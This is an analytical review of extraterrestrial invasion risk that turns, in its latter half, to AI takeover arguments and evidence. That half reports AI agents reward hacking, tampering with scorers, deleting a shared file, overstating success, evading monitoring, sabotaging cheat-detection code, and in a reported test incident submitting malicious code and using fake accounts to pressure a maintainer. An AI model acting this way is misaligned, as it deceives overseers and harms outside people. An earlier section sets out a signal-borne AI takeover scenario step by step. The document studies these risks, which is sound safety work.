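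*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the paradox comes from multiplying single best guesses. Its toy example multiplies nine unknown factors to get the chance that a star has a civilisation, with each factor equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to the middle value of 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance of it having none is about 4 in 10^44. But if you draw each factor at random from its range and repeat the calculation many times, the galaxy comes out empty 21 per cent of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny.

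When Sandberg and colleagues used realistic ranges for the terms of the Drake equation, the mean of N, the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, was 27 million, but the median was only 0.32. They found a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. These results come mostly from the wide range for fl, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins. They gave the rate at which life begins a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, since it might depend on very unlikely chemistry.

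*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (De Visscher, 2020) uses a much narrower range and gets an empty galaxy 36 per cent of the time. It leaves out the theory that life is so rare it would need many universes to begin even once, because nobody could test that theory. That's a practical reason, but it isn't evidence that life is common, so the wider range seems to better describe what people know.

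SETI, the search for signals from extraterrestrial intelligence, has found none so far. Sandberg and colleagues calculated how much different kinds of failure to detect aliens should change the estimated odds that they exist.

| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Before counting any search | 52% | 38% |
| No signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
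| No civilisation using most of its galaxy's starlight, in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Radio silence is only weak evidence against aliens, because astronomers have listened to so few stars. The absence of alien settlers is much stronger evidence, and the most relevant to invasion, because only aliens who can travel between stars could invade. The last row assumes, however, that such aliens would settle widely and permanently, and that we would notice.

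Some people think the absence of observed aliens is a bad sign for humanity. If something reliably stops life from spreading through space (a "Great Filter"), it could be a step we have already passed, like the origin of life, or a catastrophe still ahead. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, rank the absence of aliens as a bigger danger than any invasion, because it could mean that civilisations like ours always fail. They rely partly on the assumption that we should expect to find ourselves in a universe with many observers like us, which favours universes where many civilisations reach our stage and go no further.

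Sandberg and colleagues disagree. They calculate that the silence lowers the median estimate of fl by a factor of at least 7, and by a factor of 10^37 in the settlement case, but lowers the median lifetime of a civilisation by at most about half. Most of the adjustment falls on whichever parameter was most uncertain. They admit that the conclusion could change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the origin of life and intelligence to less than seven orders of magnitude.

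### Caballero's comparison with asteroids

Caballero (2022), in *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations*, uses human history to estimate the factors, assuming that aliens are about as likely to invade us as we would be to invade them. The paper then compares the result with the risk of an asteroid impact.

Caballero uses 158 invasions by 51 countries between 1915 and 2022 to try to estimate the probability that humanity in its present state would invade another civilisation. The calculation multiplies each country's share of the invasions by its share of world military spending. The United States carried out 14 of the invasions, or 8.9 per cent, and accounts for 38 per cent of the spending, which gives 3.4 per cent. The results for all 51 countries add up to about 5.1 per cent. Dividing by the world's 195 countries gives 0.026 per cent, which an allowance for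 uncertainty raises to 0.028 per cent.

The next step is to project this into the future. Over about 50 years, invasions became rarer by 1.15 per cent a year while energy use grew by 2.24 per cent a year. At that rate, people will be using 10^16 watts in 259.5 years, which Caballero takes as the point when they could travel to nearby stars. If invasions keep declining until then, the probability becomes:

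0.028% × (1 − 0.0115)^259.5 ≈ 0.0014%

Caballero multiplies this by 15,785, an upper estimate of the number of civilisations in the galaxy, and gets 0.22 malicious ones, which could live on any of at least 40 billion habitable planets. Caballero puts the chance that a planet we message is home to a malicious civilisation at 5.52 × 10^-8 per cent. He describes this as around two orders of magnitude below the chance of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs, which he puts at 10^-6 per cent a year.

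Caballero's arithmetic is off by a factor of 100. Dividing 0.22 by 40 billion gives 5.5 × 10^-12, or 5.5 × 10^-10 per cent. The printed figure comes from using 0.0014 instead of 0.0014 per cent. Correcting the error strengthens his conclusion. Caballero says that people could send 18 messages before the risk matched that of a dinosaur-killing impact, but the corrected number is about 1,800.

A more serious problem is that the 0.026 per cent figure isn't the probability of anything. It is calculated from shares, so it doesn't depend on how violent people are. If every country had invaded others ten times as often, the shares and the estimate would be the same. If every country split into two equal halves, the estimate would fall to a quarter of its current value, even though people were no more peaceful.

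The paper also compares a risk per message with a risk per year. You can only compare the two after estimating how many messages people will send each year. With no messages, the estimated risk would be zero, which can't be right if malicious aliens can travel. An average of 0.22 malicious civilisations per galaxy means roughly a one-in-five chance that ours contains at least one, and it might invade without being sent a message.

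The figure of 15,785 civilisations has the same weakness as the other single guesses. In the calculations by Sandberg and colleagues, the average number of civilisations was about 1,700 times higher and the median was less than one. Caballero is probably right that a message to any particular planet is unlikely to reach anybody, but his paper gives no good reason to rank the risk of invasion above or below the risk from asteroids.

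### When an expanding civilisation would arrive

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates when an expanding alien civilisation would reach us, without guessing at alien psychology. It models "grabby" civilisations, which spread in every direction at the same constant speed, visibly change the regions they control, and disappear only if another grabby civilisation displaces them. In the model, no new grabby civilisation can start inside a region that another already controls.

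The model estimates how often these civilisations appear by assuming that life has to get through n "hard steps", each of which would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them within time T is then proportional to T^n. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. Cancer researchers use the same mathematics, because a cell usually needs six or seven unlikely mutations before it turns cancerous.

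Estimates of n, the number of hard steps, come from the timing of events on Earth. If e hard steps have happened here so far, each step and the time remaining after the last one should average about 5.4 billion / (e + 1) years. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which suggests e is about 12. Earth has about 1.1 billion years left for complex life, which suggests e is about 4. Hanson and colleagues use six as a cautious middle value for n and consider 3 to 12 plausible. This wide range seems reasonable, since two dates from one planet are weak evidence.

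This rule makes humanity look surprisingly early. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last two thousand times as long, so most advanced life should appear in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by arguing that grabby civilisations will eventually fill the universe. This sets a deadline for civilisations like ours, which can only appear in places grabby ones haven't reached. A simpler explanation would be that planets around small, long-lived stars are bad places for life, but this would have to be true of nearly all of them.

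In the model, grabby civilisations already control a third to a half of the universe. We don't see any, which the paper takes as a sign that they expand at more than half the speed of light. Aliens that fast would already have reached us from most of the places where we could see them starting out. The paper estimates that we could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

| Scenario | 1% chance of meeting by | 25% chance by | 75% chance by |
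|---|---|---|---|
| Half the speed of light, n = 6 | 19 million years | 488 million years | 2.2 billion years |
| Three-quarters of the speed of light, n = 12 | 6 million years | 188 million years | 882 million years |

These are the times until the aliens' frontier meets ours, assuming that our descendants expand too. If our descendants don't expand, the aliens have further to travel and arrive later.

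Spreading the first 1 per cent evenly gives a rough chance per century of 1 in 19 million for the first scenario and 1 in 6 million for the second. Turchin and Denkenberger get a similar answer from a much simpler argument. Civilisations probably differ in age by billions of years, so aliens could arrive at any point in Earth's history, and the chance of their arriving this century is about 1 in 40 million. This assumes that aliens are certain to arrive once, so the chance should be lower if they may never come. All three estimates are somewhat below the long-run chance per century of an impact by an asteroid over 10 km wide.

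These estimates hold only if the arrival date is independent of human activity. Turchin and Denkenberger also discuss "berserkers", machines that arrived long ago and stay hidden until a civilisation crosses some threshold, perhaps by building AI that can improve itself. The danger would then be concentrated in centuries like this one, and billions of years without an attack would be weak evidence that we are safe now. They cite an analysis that found this scenario unlikely because we are still here and nobody has seen rival probes at war. There is no direct evidence for berserkers, but the argument from timing can't rule them out.

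People often say that fast aliens would arrive with almost no warning. This can be checked. Light from a civilisation d light years away takes d years to get here. Its frontier, moving at a fraction v of the speed of light, takes d / v years. The warning time is the difference:

warning = d × (1 − v) / v

If aliens set out from a billion light years away at half the speed of light, we would have a billion years' warning. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, we would have about 10 million years, which is still very long for us. The warning shrinks to a human timescale only if they start nearby or travel at almost exactly the speed of light, which Turchin and Denkenberger think is possible. In that case, we might first see them just before they destroyed us.

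The same formula makes an empty sky more reassuring. If aliens travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light were going to arrive within the next hundred years, we would already be able to see where they came from, unless they set out from less than about 9,900 light years away, well inside our own galaxy. The model makes neighbours that close unlikely. More than 10,000 quiet civilisations would have to appear for every grabby one before we should expect even one quiet civilisation ever to have existed in our galaxy.

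All of this depends on aliens being visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread through space without producing much that we could detect. The empty sky would then be good evidence against civilisations that harvest whole galaxies but poor evidence against quiet ones. It would make more sense to look for faint traces, or for artefacts in places like the Moon. Hanson and colleagues accept that we may have missed subtle changes, in which case they can't work out how fast the aliens are moving.

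*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* suggests that exponential growth may be impossible to sustain across a galaxy, just as it often is on Earth, so perhaps no civilisation expands the way the model requires. This is plausible for some civilisations, but it would have to be true of practically all of them to remove the risk, because a single exception could fill the galaxy.

### What they might do to us

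Discussions of alien motives tend to begin with guesswork, and Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) do not claim otherwise in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* They describe a wide range of scenarios without giving any probabilities, and they count merely detecting a signal as contact.

Some of the scenarios are good for us. Just learning that aliens exist would answer an old question, and friendly ones might teach us science or help with disease and poverty. In others, contact makes little difference because the aliens hide, live too far away, or are dull. For example, we might intercept a distant planet's old television programmes and the public might lose interest.

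The harmful scenarios include aliens attacking, enslaving, or eating us, although Baum and colleagues note that a society capable of interstellar travel has probably solved its food and labour problems. Aliens with good intentions could also decide to destroy us. If they care about the total amount of life in the galaxy, they might think they could support more of it with our resources than we do. Or they might see that we are damaging our planet and growing fast, and stop us before we threaten anyone else.

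Other aliens could hurt us by accident. They might bring a disease or an invasive species, though their biology may be too different from ours for either to spread. Their AI could escape their control and reach us, or a physics experiment could go wrong. Meeting a far superior culture might demoralise people so badly that society collapsed. Only some of these accidents would cause human extinction. Damage to the food supply, for example, might be a global catastrophe without killing everyone.

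The list has more harmful scenarios than good ones, but their number is no evidence of how likely harm is. The paper's firmest point is that aliens would probably win a fight with us, because people have had radio for little more than a century and any other civilisation is probably much older than ours. The outcome would therefore depend almost entirely on what the aliens wanted.

Baum and colleagues suggest that aggressive civilisations may tend to destroy themselves, and that those that last may have learned to live within their means, in which case they wouldn't need our planet. But Baum and colleagues also describe an exception, a civilisation that expands as fast as it sustainably can and takes everything in its path. This exception weakens the case for optimism, because fast expanders are the aliens most likely to reach us.

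Turchin and Denkenberger think that a traditional invasion, for land, slaves or minerals, makes little sense, because aliens who can cross interstellar space can get the same resources from uninhabited star systems. This is a good argument against conquest for profit, but it doesn't cover aliens who want to remove a future rival. They wouldn't need an army, because a one-tonne object moving at 99 per cent of the speed of light would hit with the energy of 130 billion tonnes of TNT, about 20 times the world's nuclear arsenal.

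### Why visitors would probably be machines

Several researchers expect any alien visitors to be machines, because living bodies are heavy and fragile and the distances between stars are enormous. De Visscher tried to test this by running the Drake equation twice, once for biological civilisations and once for the artificial intelligences they build. The second calculation included the extra hurdle of building an AI that can communicate between stars, which made AIs rarer, but in the base case they lasted longer.

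In that case, AI dominated the galaxy in 48 per cent of runs and biological life in 16 per cent, and the galaxy was empty in the rest. Giving biological civilisations the same lifespan as AIs raised their share to only 29 per cent. AI dominated more often than biological life in every version, even when life was extremely rare.

The result is less impressive than it sounds, because it depends heavily on De Visscher's rule of counting the galaxy as dominated by AI whenever both AI and biological civilisations were present. In the version with equal lifespans, biological civilisations were roughly 100 times as numerous, but the galaxy still counted as dominated by AI. The rule reflects the reasonable assumption that machines spread much faster. *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox* (Tomaswick, 2026) reports a more recent version of the idea, in which aliens have left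 the exploring to superintelligent AI.

De Visscher expects such machines to ignore us, because we would be neither a threat nor a useful resource. An AI that uses only what it needs may ignore us, but one that converts every planet it reaches would not.

Some people have wondered whether we see no signs of alien civilisations because they keep getting destroyed by their own AI. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that this can't explain the absence on its own, since an AI that had destroyed its makers could spread through space itself. If this happened often, and the AIs were visible, we should see them. Not seeing any is some evidence against a galaxy full of runaway AIs, but we can't learn much from it about whether our own AI would stay under control.

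The most recent candidate for an alien machine was 3I/ATLAS, the third interstellar object that astronomers have seen in the solar system. A survey telescope in Chile found it in July 2025. The astrophysicist Avi Loeb and two colleagues wrote that it was most likely natural but might be alien technology, possibly hostile. Its path lay within five degrees of the plane in which the planets orbit, and Loeb put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.2 per cent. The path also took it fairly close to Venus, Mars and Jupiter.

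Observations soon supported the natural explanation. The Hubble Space Telescope photographed a cloud of dust around the object, and the James Webb Space Telescope found that it was giving off carbon dioxide and water, as comets do. NASA said in November 2025 that it was a comet. The SETI project Breakthrough Listen found no artificial radio signals coming from it. The object came no closer to Earth than about 270 million km.

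Loeb kept adding to a list of the object's oddities, but any object has many features, and someone who goes through them afterwards will usually find a few that look unlikely. Even at face value, a 0.2 per cent coincidence doesn't make a spacecraft likely. If you thought beforehand that one interstellar object in a million was a spacecraft, and that spacecraft always fly in the plane of the planets, the coincidence would multiply the odds by 500, to only about 1 in 2,000. The evidence that the object behaves like a comet would then lower them.

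### Whether to send messages

METI means deliberately sending messages to extraterrestrial intelligence. Frank Drake and the staff of the Arecibo Observatory in Puerto Rico sent the most famous message in 1974, towards a cluster of stars about 25,000 light years away. People have also sent messages to nearer targets. One sent to the planet GJ 273 b should arrive in 2029, and a reply could reach us as early as 2041.

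Opponents of sending messages to aliens argue that a message can't be taken back and that whoever receives it will probably be stronger than we are. The Nobel Prize-winning astronomer Martin Ryle opposed it for fear of attack. The geographer Jared Diamond, quoted by Baum and colleagues, called astronomers who planned to transmit "naïve, even dangerous", because people have so often killed or enslaved the peoples they discovered. Baum and colleagues are more moderate and would start with simple mathematics, leaving out details of human biology, which a hostile listener could use to design a weapon.

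Supporters of sending messages to aliens think the fear is overblown. *Sending and Searching for Interstellar Messages* (2007), by radio engineer Alexander Zaitsev, treats sending and listening as two halves of one activity, since there is no point in searching unless somebody transmits. Supporters also say it's too late to hide. Radio and television signals have been leaking into space for about a century, and the oxygen in Earth's atmosphere has been a visible sign of life for hundreds of millions of years.

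A deliberate message can reach aliens who would otherwise miss our radio, so the claim that it's too late to hide is only partly right. According to figures collected by Sandberg and colleagues, aliens could pick up our ordinary radio leakage from about 59 light years away, but a beam like the Arecibo message from somewhere between 100 and 4,800 light years. Aliens too far away to detect the leakage might still see the oxygen in our atmosphere, but that wouldn't tell them about our technology.

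Turchin and Denkenberger nonetheless consider the added risk from sending messages small. Aliens capable of attacking us could probably have visited long ago, and those who can't travel pose little danger. A message increases the risk only if nearby aliens are able to attack, haven't noticed us, and have never explored. That combination is unlikely, though the argument is weaker if travel is hard and aliens only travel when they have a reason.

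The travel time also limits the risk this century. A message sent now can draw a response before 2100 only from within about 37 light years, even if the response travels at the speed of light. Over a longer horizon, the case for waiting to transmit is stronger, because waiting a few decades would sacrifice little and people might learn more about who is out there. *The Last Arecibo Message* (2024), which describes a message that a student team designed before the telescope collapsed in 2020, similarly says that senders must address the risk before they transmit.

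One newer argument for transmitting is that aliens may need to be warned about a danger from Earth. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes telling other civilisations that Earth may soon build a misaligned superintelligence, and that they should distrust later signals from here. Such an AI might try to spread by radio, because a signal travels faster than any ship.

### Harm by signal alone

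Aliens could attack us by sending a message that contains a dangerous AI. Turchin's *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI* argues that listening for alien messages is more dangerous than sending our own. The attack could work only if the AI fit in a file small enough to transmit, and if the aliens were close enough to signal us but too far away to come in person.

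Turchin's scenario begins with a beacon that astronomers would easily notice. A weaker transmitter near it repeats a long string of ones and zeros that encodes pictures line by line. The first pictures show electronic parts next to their symbols, and later ones show the circuit of a simple computer drawn with those symbols. The transmitter then sends a program for the computer to run. At 100 bits a second, it could send about 3 billion bits a year, so a one-gigabyte program would take two and a half years.

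The senders also have to persuade people to run the program. They might promise cures and cheap energy, power over rival countries, or protection from a third civilisation. Many groups could receive the same signal, and each might fear that another would run the program first. Once it is running, the AI takes over and uses Earth to transmit more copies of the message. Turchin thinks such messages would come to outnumber honest ones, because each success creates another transmitter.

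When the physicist Richard Carrigan raised a similar danger, programmers objected that aliens couldn't write a virus for computers they had never seen. This is a strong objection to a virus that infects machines directly, but it doesn't apply to Turchin's version, in which people build or simulate the alien computer themselves.

Some of the limits on invasion also don't apply to a signal attack. Aliens don't have to learn that we exist before sending a message, and may have sent it before humans evolved. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that listening exposes us to perhaps 10 billion times as many stars as our own messages could reach. The 1-in-40-million argument about timing doesn't lower this risk either, because people could only receive such a message after inventing radio telescopes and computers.

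A better reason for doubt is that fast-expanding aliens would usually arrive before there was anyone to read their messages. If aliens spread at a fraction v of the speed of light, their frontier has already covered about v^3 of the volume that their earliest signals have reached. The share of that volume still open to attack by signal is 87 per cent if they spread at half the speed of light, but only 3 per cent if they spread at 99 per cent of it.

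The other difficulty is that the attack only works if we notice the signal. A civilisation that can send a program between galaxies could presumably make its beacon obvious, and astronomers haven't found one. The senders might have designed the signal so that only a civilisation with good computers would detect it, but the only reason to think they did is that it would explain why we haven't detected one.

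## Arguments and tests that bear on AI takeover

Nobody has seen an AI takeover, but early forms of the systems that might lead to one already exist, and researchers can test them. A test can show whether a particular step in the argument that AI takeover is a risk holds for current systems, but not how likely a takeover is.

### The argument

The usual argument has four premises:

1. Companies build AI agents that plan ahead and outperform people at things that bring power, such as research, business, hacking and persuasion.
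2. Some of these agents are misaligned.
3. Power would help with most of the aims a misaligned agent might have.
4. People fail to correct the problem in time.

Companies are openly trying to build such agents and have made some progress. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which results mattered. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

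Misalignment can arise because developers don't write an agent's aims directly. They reward behaviour that looks right in training, and several different aims can produce the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

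The claim that power is useful for most aims can hold even if machines aren't ambitious. Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose between nine others. If its aims rank the ten outcomes in random order, there is a 90 per cent chance that the one it ranks highest requires staying on. Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). But developers don't pick aims at random, and an agent that only aims to finish a ten-minute task would gain little from controlling a country. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that extra resources or freedom of action could help a system reach its goal, but deny that every capable AI must therefore seek power.

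People usually fix dangerous products after the first few accidents, so the argument for takeover risk has to include a reason why this wouldn't work with AI. The standard reason is that a misaligned agent could behave well whenever it thought somebody was checking. Companies racing each other might also release an agent despite known faults. Much of the disagreement is about whether people could fix AI the way they fix other products, because a run of small, obvious failures would give them a chance to learn before a large one.

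### Putting numbers on the steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the argument into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he first circulated in 2021. He estimated how likely each premise was to hold by 2070, assuming the earlier ones did. The last two columns below show how his overall probability would change if he had given one premise 100 per cent or 10 per cent and left the others unchanged.

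| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | Total if certain | Total if 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build advanced planning agents | 65% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| There are strong incentives to use them | 80% | 6.4% | 0.6% |
| Safe agents are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive | 40% | 12.8% | 1.3% |
| Some agents seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
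| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless | 40% | 12.8% | 1.3% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% | 0.5% |

The total is the product of the six figures:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises gives about 5 per cent, an estimate he later raised to more than 10 per cent. Small changes to the premises' probabilities can change the result substantially. Lowering each by ten percentage points gives 1.6 per cent, and raising each by ten points, with the last capped at 100 per cent, gives 12.7 per cent. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave results from about 0.1 to 40 per cent.

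The estimate is also five years old. Anyone who now considers the first two premises practically certain would get 9.9 per cent by multiplying Carlsmith's other four figures. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how hard alignment is and whether people could stop AI agents that had started doing damage.

A common objection is that the premises aren't independent. Carlsmith's conditional probabilities allow for that in principle, but people find such probabilities hard to judge. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that the third, fourth and fifth premises each have an 80 per cent chance of being true if it is hard and a 10 per cent chance if it is easy. Someone who considers each premise separately will give it 45 per cent, and multiplying the three gives 9 per cent. The correct answer is the average of 0.8³ and 0.1³, which is 26 per cent.

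Dependence between the premises can also lower the overall probability. Agents that did a trillion dollars of damage would alarm every government, which might make the agents easier to stop. Carlsmith's estimate of 40 per cent for the fifth premise has to account for that reaction.

Multiplying steps also gives the probability of only one route to disaster. Any other route adds to the total.

### Losing control slowly

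In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose control even if no AI system ever tried to take it. Governments and companies serve people tolerably well partly because states need taxpayers and soldiers, and employers need workers. If AI did the work and the policing, and automated firms paid most of the tax, ordinary people would have much less to bargain with. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that depend on oil revenue, whose rulers have less reason to listen to their citizens.

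Losses of human influence in one area would speed up losses in others. Companies that relied mostly on AI could lobby for rules that suited them, and those rules could let AI do more of the work of government. AI-written news and entertainment might make these changes seem normal. Anyone who limited their use of AI would fall behind competitors who didn't. By the end, people might still vote, but their votes would have very little effect.

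It's debatable whether this is AI takeover, since people would agree to most of the steps, but it fits the definition once people want control back and can't get it. Carlsmith's estimate excludes this route because his fourth premise requires agents that seek power and do great damage.

One objection is that if AI systems did what their users wanted, the users could ask for a warning and for help in changing course. That would help, but even with good advice, each company or country would still lose by slowing down alone. Another objection is that people would still own the companies, at least for as long as courts and governments enforced their rights. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating decisions doesn't by itself mean losing control, because people may keep the right to decide, alternatives to switch to, and institutions that can reverse the arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues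 rely on historical comparisons and reasoning about incentives, which make a plausible case that the danger exists but are a poor basis for estimating its probability.

### Learning to please the grader

Developers train most leading models partly by reinforcement learning. A grader, often a program or another AI model, scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied whether this training leads models to pursue the grader's approval at the expense of what users and developers want.

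This is hard to measure because a model that serves its user and a model that serves its grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. So the researchers set the two against each other. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented news articles, academic papers and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward a certain coding style while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. The researchers then counted how often each copy used the style:

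grader gap = rate when the grader likes the style − rate when the grader dislikes it

If the copies used the style 70 and 30 per cent of the time, the gap would be 40 percentage points. A model that followed OpenAI's leadership instead would have a negative gap.

The researchers measured the gap in several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a single training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on, whether the opposing party was the user or the developer. When the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, the gap stayed small.

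Beliefs about the grader also made little difference to the early version's honesty but a large difference to the late version's. In one test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then can't finish its task without it. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

The researchers tested the method on a model that the safety organisation Redwood Research had deliberately trained to cheat. For one coding style, the model's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. A second model, which had learned to cheat less strongly, showed a much smaller gap. The method therefore seems to measure something real. But the main result comes from one training run of a 2025 model before safety training, so it doesn't estimate how often models in use today behave this way.

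The finding also makes other tests harder to interpret. A model that looks for what the grader wants may do well on a safety test because it has worked out what the test rewards.

### How often agents cheat

An agent cheats, or "reward hacks", when it finds a shortcut to a good score without doing the job as intended. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents do this in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished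 without reporting it.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The wide spread suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. But a low score could mean that a model has learned to recognise tests, and the experiment on o3 is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

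The rate also depends heavily on the task. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 attempts. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1 per cent of the successes involved cheating. The sternest warning cut the models' overall tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more after a warning. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found that all five models in a similar study cheated. Most wouldn't admit it, according to Constantin (2026) in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

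Models may behave worse in hacking challenges than in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) looked at 8,600 real coding sessions instead. About 2 per cent contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2 per cent a severe case of overstating success. One agent said that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one that it couldn't get to work. These rates are low, but companies run so many sessions that there could still be many severe cases.

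### The July 2026 test incident

AISI found much more serious conduct later that month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge in a simulated network, using seven models. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the challenge and acted against real people or organisations. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

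The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the rules. But some agents misbehaved even when they had the information they needed, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone.

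Mythos 5 might be excused if it thought the people were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this by recreating the challenge in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, 2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were bad. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. AISI (2026) adds that telling the model the target was a real person unconnected to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less, though they also said more often that they were in a test.

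Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", so the excuse about simulation explains only part of it. The investigators also found similar problems in other companies' models.

Conduct this bad seems rare in Anthropic's records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training. The search found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, and no others as serious. Measuring the incidents against all 481 million transcripts makes them look rarer than they are, because most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that did, so the result depends on how well one Claude model can spot misconduct by another.

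### From misconduct to takeover

The July incident supports some of the takeover argument's premises. The agent pursued a goal that people had given it, by means they hadn't wanted. It worked out for itself that false identities would be useful. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents used accounts it had left behind.

A takeover would require much more. The agents were trying to solve one challenge and showed no sign of seeking lasting power. None of them tried to break out of the sandbox that separated them from AISI's other systems, and AISI ended the runs within an hour of its security alert. To take over the world, agents would have to pursue their aims for months or years, acquire money and computers, hide what they were doing, and survive determined efforts to shut them down.

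Pleasing the grader also differs from seeking power. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward on its current task, which gives it little reason to plan for next year. It also argues that similar motives are at least as plausible and carry different risks. For example, a model might want approval now so that developers don't change its aims and it can gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues' measure can't distinguish this from wanting approval for its own sake.

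Some evidence suggests that AI models that learn to cheat in training can start to misbehave in more serious ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat and then trained it on coding tasks where cheating worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways nobody had trained it to. In 12 per cent of attempts at one task, it tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the other misbehaviour, which suggests that at least some of these failures have simple fixes.

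In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for sabotage in four leading models that they had not first trained to cheat. They used the models as coding assistants in a mock AI lab and found no confirmed cases of research sabotage. This is reassuring about those models, but such a test can't rule out sabotage by a model that recognises it is being tested.

### Why the present risk seems low

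*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated the risk that misaligned Anthropic models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating on several claims. The company's models probably aren't hiding strong abilities, and the misalignment it knows about will probably do little harm. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment across all its behaviour that nobody has noticed. If something goes wrong, monitoring and other safeguards are likely to limit the damage in most cases.

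Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

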